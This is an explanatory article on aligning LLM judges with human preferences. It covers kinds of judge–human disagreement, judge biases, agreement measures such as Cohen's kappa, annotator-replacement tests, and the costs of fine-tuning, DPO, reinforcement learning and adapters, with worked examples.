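# Aligning LLM judges with human preferences: the methods and what they cost

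## What it means for an LLM judge to agree with people

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, labels or compares the outputs of an AI system. Companies and researchers use judges to check chatbot replies, search results and generated code because they are faster and cheaper than human raters. A judge's verdicts are useful only to the extent that they match those of the people whose opinion counts, and often they do not. Aligning a judge means bringing its verdicts, or the figures computed from them, closer to those of chosen human raters. Engineers can retrain the model, rewrite its prompt, store expert feedback in a memory that the judge draws on, or leave the judge as it is and correct its scores afterwards. Which of these methods helps depends on how the judge's verdicts differ from the raters'.

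### What a judge takes in and gives out

A judge receives a prompt that contains the user's request, one or two outputs, and usually a rubric (the written criteria and scale). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints templates for the common formats. With its single-score template, the judge reasons step by step and then gives a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In a pairwise choice, the judge compares two responses and picks the better one. The prompt can also include a reference answer, which helps on factual questions where the judge's own knowledge may fail. Details vary widely within each format. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge gives either a whole number from 0 to 100 with no explanation, or a choice of A, B or a tie plus a confidence rating. The simplest format is pass/fail, where the judge answers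 yes or no to one question. If the judge also explains its answer, the explanation is called the rationale.

In *MemAlign*, the data company Databricks describes its tool for aligning judges and gives the example of a customer who complains of being charged twice for one month's subscription and calls this really frustrating. The support bot replies that the second charge arose because the customer updated a payment method and will reverse automatically within five to seven business days. A generic judge passes the reply because it answers the question, explains the cause and gives a timeline. The company's expert fails it because, though correct, it is too cold and should have opened with some reassurance and closed with an offer of help.

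The rating format affects how much of this disagreement is visible. On a five-point scale, the judge might give the reply a 5 while the expert gives it a 2. If both had to choose between this reply and a warmer one, they might well agree, because a pairwise choice does not depend on where the company sets its pass mark.

### Three kinds of disagreement

A judge can rank worse answers above better ones. It can also rank answers well but use the scale differently from people, for instance by giving a 4 wherever they give a 3. Or it can lack a rule that is specific to one organisation and appears nowhere in the model's training or prompt.

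Each problem needs a different fix. A difference in scale is easy to fix, because a function fitted afterwards can translate the judge's scores into human ones. A function that preserves the order of the scores cannot fix a bad ranking, so the judge itself has to change, through its weights, prompt or examples. If the judge lacks a local rule, someone has to supply it, because running the same judge more often will not produce it.

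*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that an LLM judge scored more generously than people did. Three people and the judge rated the same sample of texts that participants had written with AI help. The judge averaged 3.85 against the raters' 3.52 for texts written with GPT models, and 3.56 against 3.40 for those written with Claude models. These averages don't show whether the judge also put the texts in the right order, so the study also computed a rank correlation.

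An LLM judge can make errors of scale and ranking at the same time. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes language models taking the written test of the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. A human committee and GPT-4o both marked the exam papers. GPT-4o scored every paper higher than the committee did. It also gave 90 points to the best paper and 85 to one that the committee thought much worse, so subtracting a constant would not have corrected its marks.

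Databricks gives an example of a judge that is missing a local rule. The judge passes a database query as correct and efficient, but the expert fails it because it reads raw tables where the company requires a certified view, counts cancelled orders and skips currency conversion. The reply about the double charge is probably another example, since the demand for reassurance is a matter of house style. Labels alone would not settle this, because a judge that keeps passing cold replies looks the same in a table of scores as a judge that ranks badly. Telling the two apart usually requires the expert's rationale.

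### Systematic errors of judges

Some errors recur across tasks. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports guidance from Google that lists the main ones: judges favour longer answers, change their verdict when two answers swap places, give too much weight to grammar and formatting, and score the outputs of related models higher.

There is strong evidence that the order in which answers appear affects judges' verdicts, though the size of the effect varies widely between models. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 pairwise comparisons with expert human verdicts. It presented each pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins departed from one half. The departure was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B's verdicts were also almost perfectly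 repeatable, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, so a judge with consistent verdicts may be consistently biased.

Length seems to affect judges' verdicts less than it did. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, but they used a single pairwise prompt and warn against applying the result to other rubrics. Google is concerned that formatting can create a halo effect, in which polished presentation raises the scores for unrelated criteria such as accuracy. Its guidance suggests using a separate evaluator for each criterion.

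Findings on whether judges favour related models are mixed. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the win rate each judge gave its own model family with the rate other judges gave that family. Gemma was 3.8% more favourable to its own family and Llama 2.6%, while Qwen was 2.8% harsher. Among judges of images and text, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a positive preference in nine of twelve pairings of different Qwen-based models. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark with several frontier models as judges, found no strong pattern. One difficulty, which *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses, is that a family may win more often because its answers are better, so studies have to adjust for quality before attributing the wins to bias.

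### Measures of agreement

Exact match is the share of items on which the judge's verdict equals the human label. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's score and the human score, in points of the scale. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, compares only the order of the items and runs from −1 to 1. If people score a batch of replies from 1 to 4 and a judge gives every reply one point more, exact match is 0 and mean absolute error is 1, but rank correlation is 1. Together, these results indicate that the judge orders the replies as people do and differs only in how it uses the scale.

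For pass/fail verdicts, two further measures separate the good items from the bad. With "pass" as the positive result, recall is the share of human-approved items that the judge also passes, and specificity is the share of human-rejected items that the judge also fails. (Some authors treat a failure as the positive result, and the two names then change places.)

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If o is the observed agreement and e the agreement that two raters would reach by handing out their labels at random in the same proportions, then

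κ = (o − e) / (1 − e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two raters, missing ratings and ordered scales, where a one-point disagreement counts less than a three-point one.

A case where most items are good shows most clearly why the correction matters. Suppose experts pass 90 of 100 support replies and fail the other 10, and two judges each agree with the experts 90% of the time.

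| | Judge that passes everything | Judge that fails 16 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies passed, of 90 | 90 | 82 |
| Bad replies caught, of 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Exact match | 90% | 90% |
| Recall | 100% | 91% |
| Specificity | 0% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.56 |

For the judge that passes everything, chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0. Its 90% agreement is worthless because it catches no bad replies. For the other judge, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.84 + 0.1 × 0.16 = 0.772, which gives a kappa of 0.56. Google's guidance makes the same point about lenient judges and test sets with mostly valid items.

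Published agreement figures still need careful interpretation. Norman and colleagues report that exact match exceeded kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points for every judge on MT-Bench; for Gemini 3.1 Pro the values were 0.849 and 0.511. Chance agreement, their explanation for the gap, can account for only part of it, because with three equally common labels (A, B and tie), an exact match of 0.849 would correspond to a kappa of about 0.77. The rest of the gap probably arises because their exact match excludes items that people labeled a tie.

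### Disagreement among people

All these measures take the human label as the standard, but people also disagree with one another. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) attribute this to untrained raters, raters unsuited to the task, unclear guidelines and subjectivity. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) add that a single rater may find several verdicts correct, because the item lacks context or the rubric doesn't define its central term. For example, a rubric might ask only whether a support reply is "appropriate", without saying what that means.

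Forcing such a rater to pick one answer can lead to choosing a worse judge. Across 11 rating tasks and 8 commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validation on forced choices sometimes selected a judge up to 30% worse than the one selected when raters could mark every answer they considered reasonable. In a toxicity task, the forced choices ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh of eight, although Mistral Small was the best. A simpler fix is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both yes and no are defensible.

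Human disagreement also limits how often a judge can agree with people. Suppose two experts agree on 80% of pass/fail items. On the other 20%, any verdict matches exactly one of them, so no judge can average more than 90% agreement with the pair. A score of 85% would then be close to the best possible, but it would be mediocre if the experts agreed on 99% of items.

A fair test therefore compares the judge with a person doing the same job. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) held out each human rater in turn, measured that rater's agreement with the median of the others, and compared it with the judge's agreement with the human median. The ratings covered code summaries, commit messages (the notes programmers attach to a change) and code readability. Overall, the best judge from each original study had lower agreement than the held-out human, though the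 difference on readability was not significant. Newer models did not consistently close the gap. When rating how well a commit message explains the reason for a change, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60 to 0.64, against 0.78 for the held-out human.

Reports that judges outdo people on contested items deserve suspicion for the same reason. On the commit messages that divided raters most, GPT-4 agreed with the human median at 0.63, while the raters agreed with each other at only 0.40. But a median is less noisy than any one person's rating, and a held-out human agreed with it at 0.57, which was not significantly different from GPT-4's score. He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place on contested code summaries, and this person also seemed to beat the panel, by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. Selecting items because certain raters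 disagree lowers those raters' agreement with each other but doesn't affect an outsider's score.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

The Alternative Annotator Test, from Calderon and colleagues, gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a judge can stand in for a human annotator, which a kappa of 0.56 does not. It needs at least three annotators and about 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the judge and the omitted annotator match the remaining annotators on each item. Whichever matches better earns a point, and both earn one if they tie. If all three experts fail the cold support reply and the judge passes it, the judge loses to each of them. If only one expert passes it and the judge fails it, the judge beats that expert and ties with the other two.

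Averaging the points over the items gives one share for the judge and one for the omitted person. The judge wins against that person if its share is significantly larger than the person's share minus a margin ε, which accounts for the lower cost of machine labels. The judge passes if, after a correction for multiple comparisons, it wins against at least half of the annotators.

The result depends heavily on the margin, which Calderon and colleagues set at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. Suppose a judge does at least as well as an expert on 75% of items and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 85%. The expert has been better more often, but with enough items the judge still wins because 0.75 exceeds 0.85 − 0.2. The test is most lenient where human labels are most expensive, and a pass means the judge is good enough given the cost of those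 labels.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, developed a successor for data in which different people label different items, as in 11 of their 20 datasets. The procedure repeatedly draws a sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the judge's label, and recomputes Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if, with 95% confidence, the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10%. So if the all-human panel has an alpha of 0.6, the mixed panel's alpha can fall to about 0.56 and the judge will still pass.

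The 18 models tested as judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings of judge and dataset (35%), and in 95 (47%) when each judge used its best prompting technique. The task mattered most, with every judge passing on sentiment in restaurant reviews and none on persuasiveness. One image dataset had independently known correct answers, and the test worked as intended there. Eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

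Neither test can make up for poor human labels. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and they advise against using the test when agreement is under 0.2. A judge can also pass by following the majority of annotators while misrepresenting a minority with a different view.

### Five resources

The methods for aligning a judge draw on five resources, in very different proportions.

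Human labels are the scores, verdicts or preferences that people provide. They are counted as items times raters, so three annotators labelling 100 items produce 300 labels. The count includes the held-out set, the labelled items that a team keeps back to test the result. A label with a written rationale takes longer to produce than a ticked box.

Compute for the alignment run is the money the team spends on model calls or rented processors each time it adapts the judge. It doesn't include the cost of using the judge afterwards.

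Waiting time per judgement is the delay between submitting an item and receiving the verdict. It matters a great deal when the judge must approve a reply before the customer sees it, but hardly at all in an overnight batch.

Upkeep is the recurring work of keeping a judge aligned. It consists of collecting fresh labels, running the alignment again, and checking for drift, which is a fall in agreement caused by a change in the data, the criteria or the underlying model.

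"People and skills" covers who has to be available. Every method needs someone who can say what a good answer is. Some also need an engineer who can train a model, or a statistician who can tell whether an improvement on 100 items is likely to be more than chance.

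## Fine-tuning a judge's weights on preference data

Fine-tuning changes a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, by continuing its training on examples of good judging. It can correct a judge's bad ranking, and it can teach a local rule if enough examples show how to apply it. The approach dates from 2023, when PandaLM, JudgeLM and Prometheus trained small open models on verdicts from larger OpenAI models. Prometheus could also apply a user's own rubric. These early judges learned by imitation, and later ones add preference pairs or reinforcement learning.

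### Supervised learning on verdicts

Training starts from judging tasks with a known verdict. For a pairwise judge, each task is a question with two answers, and the label records which answer is better. These labels rarely come with a rationale, so a team that wants its judge to give reasons has to get rationales from another source.

The training examples usually come from a stronger "teacher" model. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, ran GPT-4o several times on each task and kept the full outputs, including rationales, whose verdicts matched the labels. Training then raises the probability that the judge produces this text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

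The company's expert failed the support reply about the double charge for being cold. If the teacher passes the reply, the team discards that output, but if the teacher fails it for lack of reassurance, the output becomes a training example. The filter checks only the verdict, so it also keeps outputs that fail the reply for a bad reason.

Training of this kind can make a judge's verdicts steadier, though not necessarily closer to people's. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared trained judges with their untrained backbones on an index of instability. The backbone Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.429, while the trained judge M-Prometheus-7B, a multilingual successor to Prometheus, scored 0.213.

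### Direct preference optimisation

Supervised learning makes no use of the teacher's wrong verdicts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does. Each example has a task x, a good output y⁺ and a bad output y⁻. The loss, which Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, write out in full, is for a single pair

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] ).

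π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an output, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen reference copy assigns to it, usually the model as it was before DPO. The logistic function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the ratio π/π₀ for the good output rises relative to the same ratio for the bad output.

At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the square bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good output and halves that of the bad one, the bracket becomes log 4, about 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the loss drops to 0.63. With a larger β, the same shift lowers the loss more, so the loss flattens out sooner and the model stays closer to the frozen copy.

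The loss depends only on the difference between the two outputs, so it can fall even while the good output becomes less likely, as long as the bad one's likelihood drops more. Adding the supervised loss counteracts this. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge trained on both losses. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, adding the supervised loss raised one judge's accuracy from 40.9% to 59.3%, but two others gained less than two points.

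A preference pair can contain two verdicts on the same task, as in Singh and colleagues' work, or two answers to a user's question. Training on pairs of answers teaches the model to write better answers, which improves its judging only if that skill carries over.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a judge without a teacher model. The judge writes its own reasoning and a verdict, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, without grading the reasoning directly.

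A common version is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the judge attempts each task several times and training scores each attempt against the group's mean reward. Raychev and colleagues used eight attempts. If six are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores (1 − 0.75) / 0.43 = 0.58 and each wrong one scores −1.73. Training makes the text of attempts with positive scores more likely and the text of those with negative scores less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the judge learns nothing from the task.

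Fine-tuning can make a judge much more accurate. On pairs of short stories, Raychev and colleagues measured 60.0% accuracy for an untrained 4-billion-parameter judge, 64.7% after supervised learning on a larger model's reasoning, and 83.2% after GRPO. They also tried a bonus for giving the same verdict whichever story came first, but it had practically no effect. The bonus doubled the reward for every correct attempt in a group, and GRPO cancelled the doubling when it divided by the group's standard deviation.

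Judges that reason before giving a verdict also need a token limit high enough to let them finish. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that its judge's score on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge chooses the correct answer, fell from 88.3 to 83.7 under a limit of 4,096 tokens, because some outputs stopped before the verdict.

### A small case: Together AI and RewardBench 2

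Together AI, a company that sells model training and hosting, tested whether fine-tuned open models could match GPT-5.2 as judges. It took both its training and test data from RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 prompts in six categories: factuality, precise instruction following, math, safety, focus and ties. Most prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones, but those in the ties category have several equally good answers.

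Together AI's *Fine-tuning open LLM judges to outperform GPT-5.2* (2026) is a vendor's test of its own service. The company set aside 297 examples for testing and trained on 1,498 others. It paired each right answer with each wrong one, which gave 5,407 preference pairs, and ran DPO for three passes with β = 0.1. It used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns small matrices to add to them. Training took about 1.5 hours for gpt-oss-120b and 4 hours for Qwen3 235B.

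At test time, each judge compared a right answer with a wrong one in both orders. Ties counted as misses, and Together AI attributes them largely to position bias.

| Judge | Right / wrong / tied before tuning | Accuracy before | Accuracy after DPO | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 183 / 43 / 71 | 61.6% | not tuned | $1.75 / $14.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | 186 / 63 / 48 | 62.6% | 61.3% | $0.20 / $0.60 |
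| gpt-oss-120b | 172 / 57 / 68 | 57.9% | 62.6% | $0.15 / $0.60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 149 / 54 / 94 | 50.2% | not tuned | $0.27 / $0.85 |

The tuned gpt-oss-120b judged three more of the 297 test items correctly than GPT-5.2 did. Chance alone can move an accuracy near 62% by about 5.5 points either way on a test this size, so this difference doesn't show that either judge is better. Tuning improved gpt-oss-120b by 14 items, which is more substantial, but a standard paired test would rule out chance only if no more than about 51 items had switched between right and wrong.

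Untuned Qwen3 235B matched the accuracy of the tuned gpt-oss-120b and cost only slightly more per token, so switching to this other open model would have improved accuracy as much as fine-tuning did. Qwen3's small lead over GPT-5.2 depends on counting ties as errors, since Qwen3 chose the wrong answer 63 times and GPT-5.2 only 43 times.

Results by category are uneven. Before tuning, the four judges averaged 91% on safety, 85% on factuality, 77% on math, 33% on precise instruction following and 10% on focus. *Open-Source AI Judges Beat GPT-5.2* (Crawford, 2026) reports that after tuning, gpt-oss-120b led GPT-5.2 by 10.3 points on math and 6.3 on focus. If the test set kept the benchmark's proportions, those leads amount to about three math items and five focus items. The overall lead was three items, so the tuned model would have been about five items behind in the other categories combined.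 Qwen3 235B judged four fewer items correctly after tuning, so it got worse in at least one category.

Something in the set-up probably went wrong to produce the 10% score on focus. A judge that guessed at random in each order would get 25% under Together AI's scoring, and leading models score between 80% and 98% on this category in tests by Malik and colleagues. Together AI attributes the low score to the subjectivity of quality. That seems unlikely, because Malik and colleagues made the wrong answers by having a model alter the prompt slightly, so that the answers missed the original request. A fault here would affect the whole comparison, since focus accounts for more than half of all misses.

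The training pairs also contained only answers to users' questions, with no examples of judging. The training and test items come from the same benchmark, so the gain may partly reflect traits of the benchmark's wrong answers that a company's own data would lack.

The price advantage is clearer. A judgement with 2,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens costs $0.0049 with GPT-5.2 and $0.00036 with gpt-oss-120b, about one fourteenth as much. These prices don't include the training runs.

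### A large case: Salesforce's FARE

In *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained judges on a much larger dataset of 2.5 million examples. The two models, called Foundational Automatic Reasoning Evaluators (FARE) and developed at Salesforce, have 8 billion and 20 billion parameters. They can compare two answers, rate a single one, find the faulty step in a solution, and check an answer with or without a reference.

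About 1.4 million examples came from existing datasets that people or leading language models had labelled. The team made some of the rest by inserting errors, such as an extra argument, into correct function calls. For the others, it collected up to 20 answers per question from a pool of 12 models and graded them against a known solution.

The training method sits between supervised and reinforcement learning:

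1. The current judge makes four attempts at each task in a batch.
2. A program compares the verdicts with the labels and keeps one right attempt per task at random. It drops tasks with no right attempt.
3. For a fixed share of the kept attempts, the program removes the reasoning, so that the judge also learns to give a bare verdict quickly.
4. Supervised learning updates the judge on this set, from the easiest tasks to the hardest, and the updated judge starts on the next batch.

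The judge learns from its own successful reasoning. Xu and colleagues preferred this to training on a teacher's text, which can differ too much from what the judge would write. They also preferred it to reinforcement learning, which they considered too expensive at this scale.

| Benchmark | What it tests | gpt-oss-20B (untrained backbone) | FARE-20B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | choosing the correct answer | 59.4 | 64.3 | 84.9 |
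| PPE Correctness | choosing the correct answer | 71.7 | 74.4 | 87.0 |
| RM-Bench | ignoring style | 89.9 | 90.5 | 93.8 |
| When2Call | use of software tools | 61.3 | 76.7 | 75.8 |
| ProcessBench | finding the faulty step in math | 73.9 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| VerifyBench-Hard | checking against a reference | 83.6 | 85.1 | 90.5 |

Training helped most on specialised tasks. The trained 20-billion-parameter judge matched GPT-5 on tool use and faulty steps, but its gains on ordinary comparisons of two answers were modest, and GPT-5 stayed well ahead there. A further round of training on only 15,000 pairs of code answers added 10.5 points on judging software test cases, so a broad judge can be a starting point for a narrower one.

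It is hard to tell which training method is best. FARE-8B scored 55.7 on JudgeBench and J1-8B, a judge of the same size trained by reinforcement learning, scored 42.0, but the two have different base models. But when Raychev and colleagues tested STaR, an older relative of the FARE method, it gained only 0.7 points, while GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, gained 23. STaR restarts from the original model in each round, which may explain part of the difference.

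Newer judges have reached or passed FARE's scores. The judge in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* scored 90.8 on RM-Bench. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested a family of small trained judges called Kev, and the 9-billion-parameter version scored 73% on RewardBench 2, against 76% for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5. But when the task was to pick the best of four answers on RewardBench 2, the untrained backbone did no worse than the 4-billion-parameter Kev. On the LLMBar benchmark, training added 22 points. The benefit of training depends heavily on the task, so a team should always test the untrained model too.

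### Whose preferences the labels express

Many of these results concern correctness rather than preference. A math answer is right or wrong whatever the reader prefers, and training a judge to spot wrong answers doesn't teach it how warm a support reply should be. RewardBench 2 tests correctness, although Together AI describes it as a measure of human preference. Two language models had to agree on the factuality labels, programs checked instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", and people reviewed the math and safety items. Malik and colleagues designed it to test correctness because preference labels are subjective.

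Even labels derived from human preferences can differ from them. Raychev and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on pairs of Reddit stories, each labelled by which story got more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used this judge to relabel other pairs and trained smaller judges on its labels. The 83.2% after GRPO is therefore agreement with the larger judge's labels. If the two judges' errors were independent, the small judge would agree with the votes on about 69% of pairs (0.832 × 0.79 + 0.168 × 0.21).

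Some trained judges have been tested against human labels. *Atla Selene Mini* reports much better agreement with experts on financial and medical data, and *FairJudge* (2026) reports that its judge beat general-purpose models of similar size on PandaLM's human-labelled test set. The judge built for Indian languages in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* has not been tested against Indian users' preferences.

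A company can start from a public judge, but the examples that teach its own rules have to come from its experts.

### Do trained judges age?

A common objection to trained judges is that they work only on the kinds of questions and answers in their training data. Singh and colleagues tested this on two question sets with known answers, competition math and the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. They split the models that wrote the answers into an older, weaker group, which solved 17% to 26% of the math problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%. Each judging task paired a right and a wrong answer from the same model. For math, they trained judges on 70,000 examples from one group and tested them on 2,500 pairs from each group. A judge had to pick the right answer with the pair shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

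Singh and colleagues trained three backbones with supervised learning, DPO and a combination of the two. All nine math judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. The three untrained backbones also did worse on the newer answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points, and the average drop was about 3.5 points with or without training. This similarity weakens the researchers' conclusion that judges are not future-proof. Newer models' mistakes are probably just harder to spot.

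Retraining gives better evidence that judges age. Judges trained from scratch on newer answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on newer answers than judges trained on older ones. The gain was at most 2 points with supervised learning alone and at least 4 with DPO, either alone or combined with supervised learning. On MMLU-Pro, the gain ranged from 1.3 to 4.4 points. Retrained judges lost little accuracy on older answers, where the change ranged from −3.3 to +2.1 points.

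A judge trained on older answers is still far better at judging newer ones than an untrained judge. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral judge scored 38.0% on newer math answers before training, 65.2% after combined training on older answers and 71.1% after training on newer ones. Training on older answers produced more than four fifths of the gain that training on newer ones did.

Unseen questions are a bigger problem. Judges scored up to 10.2 points lower on questions absent from their training than on training questions with new answers. Before this training, the same Mistral backbone scored about the same on both sets, so a difference in difficulty probably doesn't explain the gap. The trained judge had probably learned something about the particular questions, perhaps their solutions. A team that tests a judge on questions from its training set will therefore overestimate how well it judges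 new ones.

Singh and colleagues also tried continual training, which trains an existing judge for one more pass on newer answers. The table shows the accuracy of DPO-trained judges on newer answers to unseen math questions.

| Backbone | Untrained | Trained on older answers | Same judge after one pass on newer answers | Trained from scratch on newer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8% | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
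| Ministral-8B | 29.1% | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 38.0% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

The extra pass of continual training recovered about half of the possible gain for Llama, a sixth for Mistral and none for Ministral, and training from scratch stayed 3.7 to 4.3 points ahead. These accuracies don't support their claim that continual training largely removes the advantage of training from scratch. A longer update might do better, since the extra pass took about 1,000 training steps, compared with 2,800 for full training.

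The study covers only questions with one correct answer. How quickly a judge of tone or helpfulness becomes outdated is still unknown and may depend more on changes in the company's standards than on new models.

Transfer also depends on what the judge is used for, and benchmark accuracy is better evidence for a judge that picks answers than for one that trains other models. Raychev and colleagues used their judges to train models that write stories. The judges that reasoned first were more accurate on the fixed test, but in seven of eight matched settings the judges that gave only a verdict produced models that wrote better stories, at least as rated by the 32-billion-parameter judge. Malik and colleagues found something similar with reward models, which score answers during another model's training. High scores on RewardBench 2 correlated with good results when the reward model picked the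 best of 16 answers (0.87 across 113 models). The scores predicted results in training poorly, and reward models with a different origin from the model they trained often did badly there.

### What fine-tuning requires

The team needs access to the judge's weights, which in practice means using an open model or a vendor that offers tuning. A cheaper variant is to train only a soft prompt, a short series of learned vectors placed before the text, but this also requires access to the model's internals.

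Fine-tuning a judge takes thousands of labelled examples. Together AI used about 1,500, the FARE code update used 15,000 pairs, and Singh and colleagues used 70,000 examples. If an expert needs two minutes per verdict, 1,500 verdicts take 50 hours, not counting second opinions or a held-out set. Public data can reduce the number of labels needed for general skills, but not for rules that only the company's experts know.

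A small update to a judge's weights takes hours on a training service or a few rented GPUs. Training on millions of examples, or with reinforcement learning, takes the effort of a research project.

Together AI's *together evaluations v2* lists two ways to host the tuned model, serverless hosting for LoRA models and a dedicated endpoint. A dedicated endpoint generally costs money even when idle, so low token prices save little over a year unless the judge is used heavily enough. Each judgement can be fast because a trained judge can leave out its reasoning.

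Upkeep is the main drawback. If the rubric changes, experts have to relabel the affected examples and the team has to retrain the judge. If the team switches to a new backbone, it can keep the labels but not the learned weights, which fit only the old model. The team also needs fresh examples when new models write the answers, and Singh and colleagues' results suggest that full retraining then works better than a brief update. Each of these runs requires a held-out set of questions and an engineer who can train a model.

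## Training a small adapter on a frozen judge: the FairBotBench experiment

An engineer can also leave a judge's weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that adjusts the model's output. Like a fine-tuned judge, an adapter is trained on human labels, but it takes up far less space, and one frozen model can work with many adapters. A study of judges for shopping chatbots found large gains from this training, but also found that a better prompt can sometimes produce most of the gain without any training.

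### Soft prompt tuning

A language model uses a table to convert each token of its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) introduced soft prompt tuning, which places a few extra vectors before those of the text and trains only the extra ones. These vectors do not correspond to particular words, but the model processes them like any other input.

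Take the support reply about the double charge, and suppose three raters scored its tone 4, 4 and 3 on a five-point scale. The mean is 3.67, which rounds to 4. The training example then consists of the rubric, the customer's complaint and the reply, followed by the target: the digit 4 and a marker that ends the output. With P for the learned vectors and x for the text, the loss is

L(P) = −log p(4 | P, x) − log p(end | P, x, 4).

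Only the target counts towards the loss, so the vectors don't learn to predict the rubric or the dialogue. If the model at first gives the correct digit, 4, a probability of 0.05, the first term of the loss is 3.0. Vectors that raise the probability to 0.60 reduce that term to 0.51. The loss ignores the order of the scale, because it depends only on the probability of the correct digit, not on whether the next most likely digit is a 3 or a 1.

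An engineer can start the vectors at random values or copy the vectors of a short instruction, such as a request to rate the reply from 1 to 5, and training then changes them. Model size also matters. On the T5 models that Lester and colleagues tested, soft prompts did worse than full fine-tuning at small sizes but caught up at 11 billion parameters.

### The size of an adapter

The main alternative is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Together AI used to tune its judges. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. If W has m inputs and n outputs, B and A together contain r(m + n) numbers, where the rank r is a small number the engineer chooses.

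In Llama 3.1 8B, a rank-8 LoRA adapter can have 26 times as many numbers as a soft prompt of 32 vectors. Each of the model's token vectors has 4,096 numbers, so the soft prompt has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072. LoRA is commonly applied to the query and value matrices, two of the matrices through which tokens influence one another, and Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide describes this as the default. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 32 layers, and the query matrix in each layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. The value matrix also has 4,096 inputs but only 1,024 outputs, because the model has 8 value heads for its 32 query heads. At rank 8, the adapter therefore has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) + 8 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 106,496 numbers per layer, or about 3.4 million in all.

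| Trained part of Llama 3.1 8B | Trained numbers | Storage at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt of 32 vectors | 131,072 | 0.26 MB |
| LoRA, rank 8, query and value matrices | 3.4 million | 6.8 MB |
| LoRA, rank 8, all matrices in each layer | 21 million | 42 MB |
| All weights | 8 billion | 16 GB |

The third row follows from the counting formula in *Turbo Connection* (2026). That row is probably the fairer comparison, because Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA on the attention matrices alone did worse than LoRA on the other matrices, even with the same number of trained parameters. Thinking Machines matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets by applying LoRA to all matrices.

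Training time and memory use don't shrink in proportion to the number of trained parameters, because every training example still has to pass through the whole frozen model. When Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3, LoRA reduced the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000, but it cut memory use by about 70% and sped up training by only 25%.

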